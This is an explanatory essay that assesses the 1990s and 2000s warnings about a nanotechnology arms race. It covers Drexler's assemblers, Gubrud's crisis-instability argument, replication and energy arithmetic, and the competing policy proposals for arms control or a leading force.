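# What the nanotechnology arms race warnings of the 1990s and 2000s got right and wrong

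## What was molecular manufacturing, and who warned of a race for it?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which programmed machines would build objects of ordinary size by placing molecules one by one. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 journal article and popularized it in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. Over the next two decades, a small group of futurists, physicists and policy writers warned that states would race to build such machines, and that the race could end in war. Nobody has built the machines, and the race they described did not take place.

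The warnings predicted that molecular manufacturing would arrive, probably within a few decades, and claimed that rivalry over it would be dangerous if it did. The second claim can be plausible even if the prediction was badly wrong, because no race ever started that could have tested it.

### The machines

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a single atom is a few tenths of a nanometre across. *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, notes that if a nanometre were magnified to the length of a nose, a red blood cell would be as large as the Empire State Building. Scientists can work at this scale with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which dates from 1981 and detects single atoms using a fine needle and a tiny electric current. In 1989 a team at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials.

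Pushing atoms around a surface one at a time is a demonstration that falls far short of manufacturing, for which Drexler wanted machine tools. His central device was the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares to an industrial robot. It would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a workpiece and press it into place until it bonded, a process called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a solution and react when they happen to meet in the right way, whereas in mechanosynthesis the tool controls where the bond forms. The push of the arm can also supply energy that the reaction would otherwise lack.

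Living cells already contain a machine roughly like this. The ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and adds amino acids one at a time to a growing chain that becomes a protein. An assembler would also follow instructions and add one part at a time, but it would change its tool tips to make several kinds of bond, while the ribosome makes only one. It would also control the position and angle of every part in three dimensions. Drexler's supporters took the ribosome as proof that molecular machines can work. A large part of the dispute over feasibility came to be about whether the ribosome is also evidence that a machine with an assembler's far wider abilities could work.

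Drexler's design did go somewhat beyond analogy. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, describes a manipulator arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with about four million atoms in 49 parts, excluding the base. He calculated that the arm, which existed only on paper, could add a molecular fragment to the correct end of a carbon double bond with perhaps one error in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

A single arm of that size would take far too long to make anything visible, so assemblers would first have to make more assemblers. Their number would double each round, so one assembler would become 2<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* rounds. Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), supposed that a round might take as little as fifteen minutes. At that pace, one assembler would become about a trillion in forty rounds, or ten hours, given enough materials and energy. Drexler imagined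 pumping assemblers into a vat and growing a large rocket engine in less than a day.

By the early 1990s Drexler had also worked out a factory version, in which the machinery stays put and the parts move. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, from a 1991 book he wrote with Chris Peterson, illustrates the idea with an automated plant of conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster. A desktop-sized machine of this kind was later called a nanofactory. It would hold vast numbers of fixed molecular tools and could make, among other things, another nanofactory.

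The word "nanotechnology" has had several meanings. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler then made it famous as a name for his own proposal, but by about 2000 most scientists were applying it to the study and use of nanoscale materials, particles, coatings and electronics. This mainstream nanotechnology needs no assemblers. Its early products included sunscreens and stain-repellent clothing, and Jürgen Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) also lists the layered heads of magnetic disk drives. Drexler complained in 2003 that if research on waterproof fabric coatings counted, the term had "become almost meaningless", and he took to saying "molecular manufacturing" instead. The distinction matters when judging the race warnings, because a government could spend heavily on "nanotechnology" without bringing an assembler any closer.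 The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US research programme that began in 2000, funded the mainstream kind.

Gray goo caused further confusion. Drexler's 1986 book described this accident, in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world, and it drew far more public attention than anything the group wrote about rivalry between states. Drexler soon backed away from the idea, arguing in 1990 that a replicator built to work in a vat of special fluid could no more survive in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical uses of the technology, later calculated that purpose-built replicators could in theory devour the biosphere in under three hours, but would give off so much heat that the authorities would notice at once. A version slow enough to escape notice would need about twenty months. The Foresight Institute's *A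 bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* recounts that Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper in 2004 meant to end concern about the accidental version.

None of this affects the military worry, which is about an arms race in machines that stay under control and do exactly what their owners want. Drexler and Peterson had already written in 1991 that the main danger was deliberate abuse. The forecaster Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, also thought hostile use was "the bigger danger".

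### Two kinds of instability

Those who warned of a race could describe the danger between states in terms that strategists had developed during the Cold War. Gubrud defines these terms most clearly.

Arms race instability exists when surging ahead of a rival brings a large advantage, so each side feels driven to build faster. The pressure goes away if the rival can match every increase and a small lead changes nothing. Intercontinental missiles created this kind of instability at the end of the 1950s. Planners in the United States and the Soviet Union had to assume that an enemy with enough missiles could destroy their air and missile bases with only minutes of warning, and both sides thought coming second was too dangerous.

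Crisis instability exists when striking first brings such a large advantage that each side is tempted to do so in a crisis. The standard example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Soviet missiles on the island further shortened the warning time, and President Kennedy's top military advisers urged an immediate assault. Gubrud believed that the Soviet commander would have responded with his tactical nuclear weapons, and that each government would then have concluded that general war had started and tried to strike first.

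An arms race can continue even as the temptation to strike first shrinks. Nuclear arsenals kept growing for years after 1962, but both sides came to own weapons that could survive an attack, some of them hidden in submarines, and a first strike stopped looking like a way to win. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing would bring both problems back together.

### The warners

Drexler came to the subject from space colonisation, which he had studied as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. His 1981 article mentioned the dangers in one sentence at the end, but *Engines of Creation* devoted two chapters to them and argued that a state with the first working assemblers could expand its military power fast enough to upset the existing balance. The year the book came out, he and Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute, a California non-profit.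 The institute says it was founded to secure the benefits of such technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse.

The institute drew a modest audience. About 150 people attended its first conference, in 1989. By November 1998 attendance was about 300, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), and more than half of those attending came from company, university or government laboratories. Many of the scientists came for the chemistry and physics and had little interest in assemblers. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, noted that a National Academy of Sciences panel on self-assembling materials had also left out Drexler, although it cited many of the same works Smith did.

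Admiral David Jeremiah was the most senior figure to speak to this audience. He had retired from the US Navy after serving as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military post. In November 1995 he spoke on "Nanotechnology and Global Security" at Foresight's fourth conference, in Palo Alto. Much of the speech was about war in general. According to Altmann's summary, he listed likely causes of future conflict, including ethnic strife, migration, competition for resources and the technological revolution itself. Jeremiah expected information to matter more and more in battle. He foresaw miniature sensors scattered in very large numbers, implants to enhance the human body, and robots coming to dominate among combatants and weapons. He speculated that molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence together might even produce humanoid robots with artificial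 brains, for nations short of soldiers or averse to bloodshed.

People remember the speech for Jeremiah's claim that military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons to radically change the balance of power". Kosal (2010), in *Nanotechnology*, still quoted the line on a lecture slide fifteen years later. The claim is about power among states, so it is narrower than it may sound. A technology could upset that balance by producing ordinary weapons very quickly and cheaply, even if no single weapon matched a hydrogen bomb. Jeremiah was also speaking as a retired officer, so his remark did not commit the Pentagon to anything.

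He went on to ask how anyone could prevent mischief with such a technology, and he mostly cautioned against clumsy restrictions. As Stanford University's *Nano-tech* quotes him, "the uninformed policy maker" was likely to impose limits that held back useful commercial development while "permitting those operating outside the restrictive bounds to gain an irrevocable advantage". If a lead can become irrevocable, every state has reason to fear falling behind, which is how arms race instability looks to a state in the race. Jeremiah concluded that the law-abiding should not restrict themselves.

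Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, started from a similar premise two years later and came to favor arms control. He presented his paper as a poster at the next Foresight conference, but much of it criticizes Pentagon planners for hoping to stay ahead of every rival indefinitely. Of the group's work, it comes closest to a full theory of the race. He thought that advanced artificial intelligence would raise similar dangers, with or without assemblers. In 1997, he wrote, "there isn't any race and no one is even close." He expected one to begin when assemblers seemed achievable within perhaps five years of effort.

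Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a much wider public. His *Wired* magazine essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Joy 2000) warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. He fits the list only loosely because, although he cited the nuclear arms race as a precedent, he most feared that individuals and small groups would be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

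The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) began publishing in January 2003. It was essentially two people, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, whom The New Atlantis describes as a social activist and a nanosystems theorist. They wrote for policymakers and the interested public, and wanted governments to have a policy before the technology appeared. In his 2005 IEET essay, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder worried, as Gubrud had, that countries able to make everything at home would lose the mutual dependence that gives them a reason to keep the peace.

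Altmann came from outside this circle. He was a physicist at the University of Dortmund who had worked on disarmament since 1985, and the German Foundation for Peace Research funded his study in 2002 and 2003. He finished the resulting book in 2004, and it appeared in 2006, for readers in arms control and strategic studies. Most of it covers military uses of mainstream nanotechnology that he thought possible within ten to twenty years, such as metal-free firearms, very small missiles and implants in soldiers' bodies. He discussed molecular manufacturing separately, as something that might never materialise. His forecasts are therefore easier to check against later events than the other warnings.

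Altmann remarked on how little anyone had written about military nanotechnology, and his survey of the literature takes up about twelve pages. Some of the works he surveyed do not warn of a race. In a 1999 article in a US Army journal, for instance, Lonnie Henley described swarms of cheap attack robots and asked whether the United States would take the lead in this kind of warfare.

The people who gave these warnings did not reach their views independently. Jeremiah and Gubrud both spoke at conferences that Drexler's institute organised, Joy quoted Drexler, and Phoenix wrote with him. Even Altmann thanked Gubrud for comments on his manuscript. Their agreement that assemblers might be coming is therefore weak evidence that they were, since most of it goes back to Drexler's designs. The reasoning about what rival states would do with assemblers relied less on Drexler, because Gubrud and Altmann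 could draw on decades of Cold War strategy and arms control.

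## Why was the race expected to end in war?

Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, gives the fullest account of how a race in molecular manufacturing could turn into a war. The United States was then spending nearly as much on its forces as the rest of the world combined, and Gubrud thought other countries didn't try to match it mainly because doing so would cost too much. Machines that copy themselves would remove that restraint, since weapons would cost little more than the matter and energy in them. He pointed out that most countries have enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Military strength would come to depend on how good a country's machines were and how early it started using them.

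### From copying machines to a first strike

Gubrud imagined a military buildup in stages. Self-copying machines would multiply until they ran short of material or energy, which could take only hours at fifteen minutes a generation. They would then build more specialised machines, which would make the weapons. Each later stage would take minutes to hours, so the whole buildup might be finished within a day. He allowed that early systems would be slower and would need purer feedstock, more energy and special facilities such as vats of fluid.

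A government that suspected a rival of having started to multiply its machines would be under great pressure to do the same, because it would fall behind by another factor of two for every generation that its own machines sat idle. Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack, so waiting for proof would be dangerous. He also doubted that countries would own such machines for long without using them to arm. A state that could multiply its forces many times over at low cost would have to choose to keep them small, and its neighbours would have to trust it to keep doing so.

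That explains a race but not a war, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without fighting each other directly. Gubrud's argument that the race would end in war depends on where the new weapons would be. Nobody owns the high seas or the space around the Earth, so both sides' machines would spread through them. As the machines multiplied, each would be closer to its nearest enemy, and an attack would take less time to reach its target. If two hostile devices are a metre apart and one fires a projectile at a kilometre per second, the projectile hits in a thousandth of a second. A warning travelling at the speed of light covers only 300 kilometres in that time.

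An attacker could therefore send out an encrypted order in advance and strike everywhere at the same instant. The victim's machines might have instructions to retaliate automatically, but many would be destroyed before they could act. Each round of building would pack the two forces closer together and increase the advantage of striking first, so the arms race itself would produce crisis instability.

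Gubrud expected missile submarines to lose their safety too, because swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything that large at sea. Orbit would be even less stable, since weapons there might include beams that travel at the speed of light. Land borders would be somewhat more stable, because missiles still have to cross some distance to reach their targets, however many there are. But a country facing fast missiles massed on its border could expect terrible damage in the first minutes of a war, unless it attacked first.

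He expected skirmishes well before that point. Each side would want to capture samples of the other's machines, spy across borders and grab unclaimed material in the oceans and in space. A commander might also think a war limited to those areas was acceptable because it would spare the cities.

Gubrud spent much of the paper on whether nuclear weapons would discourage all of this, as one would expect. He described several ways a country could protect itself against them. Replicating machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Factories could build almost any number of small interceptors. Insect-sized devices could slip into a rival's territory and quietly disable its missiles. A country that combined these measures might start to believe it could win a war against another major power.

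Its rivals could respond, though, by building more nuclear weapons. Gubrud estimated that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade using only conventional technology, and that the United States could build hundreds of thousands. He found it easy to imagine millions being built with molecular manufacturing. States might also build weapons designed to spread radioactivity over whole regions, since radiation would probably damage very small machines easily.

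Gubrud did not fully settle whether nuclear deterrence would hold. He first says that nuclear weapons in such numbers "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", but he concludes that deterrence "will become obsolete" because he doubts that commanders, "human or otherwise", would stay calm while their forward forces were so exposed. This is a guess about how people behave under pressure, and it is weaker than his argument from the positions of forces mixed together at sea.

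### Trade and hidden arsenals

In his 2005 essay for IEET, Treder argued that mutually assured destruction and trade had so far prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both.

Treder expected self-sufficient countries to have less reason to keep the peace, and he also worried about the transition to self-sufficiency. China relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and he thought economic turmoil could lead to violence there once foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods. Gubrud had already predicted that trade would shrink. He also thought the same technology could lead to new quarrels by making it practical to mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space, where ownership is unsettled.

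How much a loss of trade would raise the risk of war depends on how far trade keeps the peace. The European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and went to war anyway. Self-sufficiency would also remove some old motives for fighting, because a country that needs no foreign oil has no reason to send an army to secure it. The effect could go either way, so this is one of the less convincing steps in the argument that the race would end in war.

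Treder's argument about counting weapons was stronger. A nuclear programme needs a large research effort and a lot of industry, which other governments can track. A nanofactory would be a general-purpose machine that could switch from making medical equipment to making weapons within a day, so a rival would have to estimate what a country could build next week as well as what it had already built. Treder thought this would be nearly impossible. He conceded that the uncertainty might make governments more cautious, but he feared it would also tempt them to attack before a neighbour acquired the technology. He also expected many more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons, which would give regional conflicts more chances to spread.

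This idea was not entirely new either. Gubrud had mentioned "virtual" arsenals in 1997, and Phoenix's 2003 article *Molecular Manufacturing* warned that faster weapons development would leave less opportunity for surveillance. Treder added an explanation of why the Cold War balance would not carry over. Mutually assured destruction requires each side to believe that the other could still hit back after an attack, and both could believe this because missiles and bombers are large and fairly easy to count. Inspectors would find it much harder to count designs stored on a computer. Treder and Phoenix, CRN's founders, later included "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war" among the technology's dangers in *Small Machines, Big Choices*.

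### A race among friends

None of these steps requires an aggressive government. Drexler and Peterson made that point in 1991, in a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*. The chapter tells four stories about how assemblers might arrive, meant as aids to thinking rather than predictions. In the first, careless enthusiasm ends with a runaway replicator that eats everything. In the second, democracies outlaw the technology, which drives it into secret government programmes and extremist groups.

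The third story is about an arms race. Japan, isolated and somewhat defensive after years of trade disputes, builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory with help from its big corporations. The organisers invite no foreign researchers, and they announce impressive results but keep their methods secret. The secrecy hardly slows anyone down, since a French laboratory soon builds an assembler on different principles. The Europeans keep their details quiet too, to stay competitive. The Americans follow a year later with Department of Defense money.

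At first the products are sensors, electronic devices and scientific instruments, some of them useful even at a hundred dollars a molecule. Japan sees a chance to escape its dependence on foreign food and raw materials, and investment soars. Then strategists start to play war games. As they keep looking, they find more ways for a country with better technology to make a safe preemptive move against everyone else, while defences seem possible in principle, "but not in time".

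In the story, the great powers have been at peace with each other for years, and none is particularly hostile. But they no longer have a common enemy, and trade disputes over outdated products hinder cooperation on new ones. Military planners have to worry about what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. So research that began as a commercial secret becomes a military secret, and the first advanced products are weapons, developed "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". Negotiators try to keep pace with the engineers, and the story breaks off mid-sentence, before any war.

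In the fourth story, much the same technology arrives, but things go well. The main differences are political. Economies have grown closer together, allies still cooperate on defence, and scientists publish their results as usual. Secret programmes exist, but they fall behind because their staff cannot talk freely with other researchers. Drexler and Peterson evidently thought the danger depended a good deal on how well countries were getting along before the first assembler worked. The details of the third story reflect 1991, when many Americans expected Japan to overtake them, but its account of how secrecy spreads does not depend on which country is ahead.

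### The arithmetic of a head start

Gubrud's rule is that each lost generation puts a side behind by another factor of two. So if two sides start from the same base, capacity doubles every *T*, and one side starts later by a delay *D*, the early side is ahead by a ratio of 2<sup>*D*/*T*</sup> while both are growing.

With Gubrud's fifteen-minute doubling time, a one-hour delay is four doublings, which gives the side that is ahead a 16 to 1 advantage. If capacity takes a year to double, a three-month delay gives an advantage of only about 1.2 to 1, which a defender might make up for with better tactics or favourable ground. The advantage therefore depends on how long the delay is compared with the doubling time. Forty doublings, which would take ten hours at Gubrud's rate, would turn one assembler into a trillion, or a kilogram of machinery into a billion tonnes.

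The formula stops applying, however, once the leader runs out of resources. The table below shows two sides that start an hour apart with one kilogram each. Both double their mass every fifteen minutes until they reach a ceiling of about 1.1 billion tonnes.

| Hours after the leader starts | Leader | Laggard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 kg | 1 kg | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,050 tonnes | 66 tonnes | 16 to 1 |
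| 10 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 69 million tonnes | 16 to 1 |
| 10.5 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 275 million tonnes | 4 to 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1 to 1 |

The laggard started one hour late, so it catches up exactly one hour after the leader hits the ceiling. A head start alone therefore never brings lasting dominance. It gives the leader a large but brief advantage, and the leader would have to attack during that time to benefit. If slower machines double capacity only once a year and a rival starts a year late, the leader is ahead by only 2 to 1 but has a full year at the ceiling to plan and carry out an attack.

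A short-lived lead can be dangerous because the state that holds it may feel pressure to attack before losing it. Gubrud feared that a weaker state might start building in secret and feel this pressure once its enemies noticed. An established power might also attack if it saw a challenger catching up quickly.

He also thought it unrealistic to assume that both sides would have equally good machines. A head start multiplies the leader's numbers by a fixed ratio, which a rival whose machines double faster can overcome. Suppose the leader's machines double every twenty minutes and the laggard's every fifteen. If the leader starts one hour earlier, the laggard catches up four hours after the leader began, and then pulls away. Neither side could be sure in advance whose machines were faster, so neither could be sure that starting first would be enough. Territory matters too, because a country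 with twice the usable material and energy can ultimately build more machines, and that advantage lasts.

### How fast could the machines multiply?

The arithmetic depends on the doubling time, and Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes is close to two others. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) cites a calculation by Drexler that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or roughly seventeen minutes, and the fastest bacteria divide every fifteen to twenty minutes. But bacteria can live on only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. They also mainly make more bacteria, whereas an arms buildup needs machines that can make many different things.

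The most detailed design from the warners' circle was slower. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) described a machine about a metre across that would make four kilograms of product per cycle. Phoenix assumed a three-hour cycle, an estimate he called "plausible, though not defensible". He wrote that a fifteen-minute cycle might be possible but "may be overly aggressive". The factory would weigh about twice as much as it could make in one cycle, and would need an extra cycle to replace parts damaged by radiation. It would take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours, to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle also give twelve hours.

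With a twelve-hour doubling time, a rival that starts an hour late is only about 6 per cent behind. A rival that starts a full day late is behind by 4 to 1, and growing from one kilogram to a billion tonnes takes twenty days. That is still very fast by the standards of any real arms programme, but unlike a race decided overnight, it gives governments time to check a report, call each other and start their own machines.

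Engineers would also have to design and test the machines. In 1996, Ted Kaehler objected that the need to test each new product would prevent any sudden jump in ability. Phoenix replied that engineers could design and simulate most of the factory beforehand, and that rapid building would make debugging more like software work. He calculated that going from a single working assembler to a full nanofactory could take about 40 days, through some sixty devices, each about twice the size of the last. This estimate assumes that every device works the first time.

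The objection still partly holds for weapons. Replication gives a country more copies of what its engineers have already designed, and a new kind of weapon may fail the first time it is used in combat. A government could prepare designs in peacetime, but that takes years, and its rivals may be doing the same. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, an essay written for the effective altruism movement, predicts a long period of development with clear warning signs. If that is right, countries would probably enter the final stage of the race more evenly matched than if one of them had made a surprise breakthrough.

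By Freitas's figures, the atmosphere alone contains about 500 times the carbon needed for a billion tonnes of diamond-like machinery. But the machines would need particular molecules rather than raw air, and Phoenix could not estimate the cost or availability of these molecules without knowing how the assembler worked. He suggested that nanofactories could build compact chemical plants to make them, but those plants would then have to multiply as quickly as the rest of the machinery.

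Energy is a harder limit. Phoenix put the need at up to 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, including cooling. At that rate, a billion tonnes would take 250,000 terawatt-hours, which is more than two years of world energy use at the 1998 level of about 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts (Freitas 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*). If the last doubling took fifteen minutes, it would draw about three times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

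Other estimates of the energy needed vary widely. Freitas used about 100 megajoules per kilogram for the chemical steps, one-ninth of Phoenix's figure, and even then the last doubling would need about a third of all that sunlight. Drexler thought a thousandth of Freitas's figure was possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas and Merkle calculated that a first-generation assembler would use 4 to 17 times as much energy as Phoenix assumed.

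Energy supply would eventually slow this growth. At Phoenix's figure for the energy needed per tonne, the world's entire 1998 energy supply could produce about 12,000 tonnes of machinery every fifteen minutes. A side with all of that power would reach 12,000 tonnes in about six hours and could not double again on schedule. To keep growing exponentially, it would have to build new power sources. Phoenix thought that a lightweight solar collector could generate as much energy as was used to make it within a few days, so the arsenal would then double every few days at best. Growth would also require a lot of land. On his figures for desert sunlight, making a billion tonnes in a year would take a solar field about the size of Arizona. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a recent analysis of how fast automated industry could reproduce itself, also finds that energy production is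 the tightest bottleneck with current technology, though it does not cover atomically precise manufacturing.

A billion-tonne arsenal built overnight is not credible, given the energy figures in the warnings themselves, but a smaller one might be bad enough. A country with a tenth of the world's 1998 energy supply would stall at about 1,200 tonnes, which is still more than a billion weapons weighing a gram each. The energy limit makes Gubrud's timetable look wrong for the largest arsenals, but it barely weakens his point that an early start could matter.

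### Would anyone get far enough ahead to attack?

Gubrud thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead. He expected the cost of the technology to rise steeply for anyone who wanted it early, so even a country that spent enormous sums would get at most a few years ahead. Several countries had the necessary science, and most of them would probably develop the technology at about the same time. Nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined. He doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then, or that a democracy would start an unprovoked war against even a big rival without nuclear weapons.

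A successful attack on a nuclear-armed country would also be very difficult. Gubrud pointed out that a defence against nuclear missiles has to be nearly perfect, because a single missile can do unacceptable damage. If the defender stops 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads, ten still get through. A sudden victory at sea or in orbit would leave the loser's land-based missiles intact, so the attacker would have to disable them at the same time and be confident it had found them all.

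But Gubrud's argument did not require a decisive lead to be likely. He wrote that the fear of one was "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". Each country would build to keep the others from getting that far ahead, and together they would create the crowded, unstable oceans and orbits he had described. Showing that a decisive lead is improbable is therefore not enough to refute him. But his argument does depend on what governments believe, which better information about each other's programmes could change.

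Umbrello and Baum's later assessment, *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), was less gloomy. They tried to add up the technology's good and bad effects across society, including its military effects. They agreed that it could make powerful weapons cheap and set off arms races, but thought that people might be overstating both concerns. Of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They wrote that comparable races did not happen with chemical or biological weapons either.

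These comparisons are useful but inconclusive. The two countries that did race were the world's two strongest rivals, the kind of pair Gubrud worried about. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and hard to make, while his argument assumes weapons that are cheap and easy to make. The biological example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. However, some of Gubrud's own evidence supports Umbrello and Baum. He noted that both superpowers could have built several times as many warheads as they did but saw no reason to.

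Umbrello and Baum also asked which weapons countries would choose to make. Most states have been moving toward precise weapons with small explosive yields, which achieve military aims with less unintended destruction. These weapons are expensive, but molecular manufacturing could make them cheap. The United States and Russia might then feel able to give up nuclear weapons, which would remove the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Umbrello and Baum considered this potential benefit very large. They weighed it against the danger that terrorists or rogue states could build powerful arsenals and hide them, though better sensors might help others find them. They thought the two effects might cancel out, and "tentatively" expected the overall military effect to be good. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also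 says that the technology might favour defensive or less catastrophic weapons, and that it is unclear whether developing it would be good or bad overall.

Umbrello and Baum disagree with Gubrud largely about what cheap precision weapons would do to nuclear arsenals. They treat the new weapons as a replacement, so a country with enough of them no longer needs nuclear ones. Gubrud expected a country behind in the technology to see the new weapons as a threat to its missiles, and to respond by building more missiles and hiding them better. Both views could be true of different countries. A state confident in its new weapons might be glad to give up its nuclear ones, but it would need its weaker rivals to do the same, and they would have the most reason to refuse.

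## What did the warners want governments to do?

Drexler, Gubrud and Joy agreed that molecular manufacturing could be catastrophic, but they gave governments incompatible advice. Drexler wanted the democracies to build assemblers first. Gubrud wanted rival states to monitor one another and eventually to share a single security system. Joy wanted nobody to build assemblers. They disagreed mainly about whether inspectors could detect cheating, how far ahead the first builder would be, and whether anyone could trust that builder.

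### Getting there first

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called whoever first develops assemblers the "leading force", and he assumed that a government or a group of governments would control it. His main worry was that dangerous replicators would be possible for some time before there was a defence against them. A replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

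Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent during that time. Engineers could work behind several walls, or in space. They could build replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies, or that needed a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Theft would be harder to prevent, because thieves are intelligent. He proposed giving people most of what they would want from an assembler, so that fewer would try to steal or reinvent one. The leading force would hand out limited assemblers that could make houses, cars or computers, but that ordinary owners could not reprogram to make weapons.

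Scientists and engineers would need more freedom than that, and for them Drexler imagined the sealed assembler laboratory, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. Its workspace would be no wider than a human hair but would hold millions of assemblers. Sensors, a diamond shell and a small incendiary charge would surround it, and any attempt to break through would set off the charge and destroy the contents. Users could get information out, but no objects. *Safety Accidents and Abuse*, a later account from the Foresight Institute, points out that to a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person.

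Drexler also suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made. He expected these to rely on protein machines that would soon be obsolete, so the leading force could destroy the designs without slowing its own work, while a rival would have to start from the beginning. He called such measures delaying tactics. He thought only totalitarian policing of the whole world could stop other groups indefinitely, and that this would be about as dangerous as the problem.

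The delay would give the leading force time to develop active shields, automated defences that would attack dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack germs. Engineers and hobbyists would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others designing defences, and the most promising shields would then be tested in space. Drexler hoped that automated engineering systems, working a million times faster than people, could do a million years' worth of engineering on the shields in a single year.

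In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called some of these safeguards naive. He objected that nothing could prevent a shield from developing an autoimmune problem and attacking the biosphere. Drexler's programme of tests is a partial answer, but a shield would also have to recognise threats that nobody had thought to test it against. The comparison with biology supports both men, because immune systems have long held off microbes but sometimes attack the body they protect.

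The political side of the plan is harder to defend. Drexler expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, which he thought it would probably use to stop any opponent from catching up. The shields would then only have to stop what someone could build in secret, rather than what someone could build with the resources of half a continent. But he also wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how they could do both, because stopping a large country from catching up means stopping work in that country's laboratories. Drexler also predicted that Soviet leaders would find out about a secret Western programme and might attack while they still could.

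He hoped that well-designed institutions would reassure them. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough that they could proceed carefully without panicking, to work as openly as they could under strong checks and balances, and to offer the Soviets a part in the project. He thought even a rejected offer would calm fears a little. He concluded that a balance of power between the two blocs would not last, because a lag of a single day could be fatal. Even perfect equality might not help, since two equally matched gunmen with their weapons drawn would each still gain by shooting first.

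Drexler's plan works only if the leader is far ahead and its enemies believe its promises. But the longer the lead, the harder the promises are to believe, because the enemies could do less if the leader broke them. Gubrud expected a lead of a few years at most, and thought the leader would have only that long to choose between imposing a world order and facing armed rivals.

### Joint control

Gubrud expected people to dismiss a ban on using assemblers to make weapons as impossible to verify. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that the most threatening part of a buildup would be the sheer mass of weapons, and proposed that states promise not to produce such masses or prepare the facilities for them. So that others could check, each state would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory, which Gubrud called voluntary transparency.

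Phoenix's energy estimate suggests that this could work against a country that built its arsenal quickly, but that a country building slowly would be much harder to catch. On his figures, an arsenal of 1,200 tonnes would take 300 gigawatt-hours to build. Finishing it in twelve hours would require the full output of about 25 large power stations, which monitors would probably notice. Spread over a year, the work would need only about 34 megawatts, which a single large industrial site might use.

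Several of Gubrud's other proposals did not depend on assemblers. He thought the most important immediate step, besides continuing nuclear disarmament, was a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. He also wanted states to settle who owned the resources of the oceans and space before anyone could exploit them on a large scale. Although he had argued that nuclear weapons might help keep the peace between countries with assemblers, he still wanted states to finish nuclear disarmament. He thought it inexcusable to leave people exposed to nuclear war when the major powers had so little to fight about. Eventually, he thought, only a single global security regime could prevent the next world war, though nations would keep their own laws at home.

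Gubrud admitted that a weak control regime would probably collapse in a serious crisis, as frightened governments withdrew from it. He therefore wanted controls set up early, while countries were at peace. But he also saw that arms control has no natural supporters except a worried public, and that the public worries least in peacetime. He had no solution to that problem. His plan requires great restraint from every major power at once, though it does not depend on the goodwill of a leader.

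CRN wanted a permanent international body to oversee the use of molecular manufacturing. Treder presented the proposal at a conference in Darmstadt in 2003 and reported on it in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* ("MNT" stands for molecular nanotechnology). The body would have to let people invent things and give them away, protect commercial designs, and handle security threats that crossed borders. "We don't need it today," Treder said, but he thought it might take twenty years to create and that the technology could arrive sooner.

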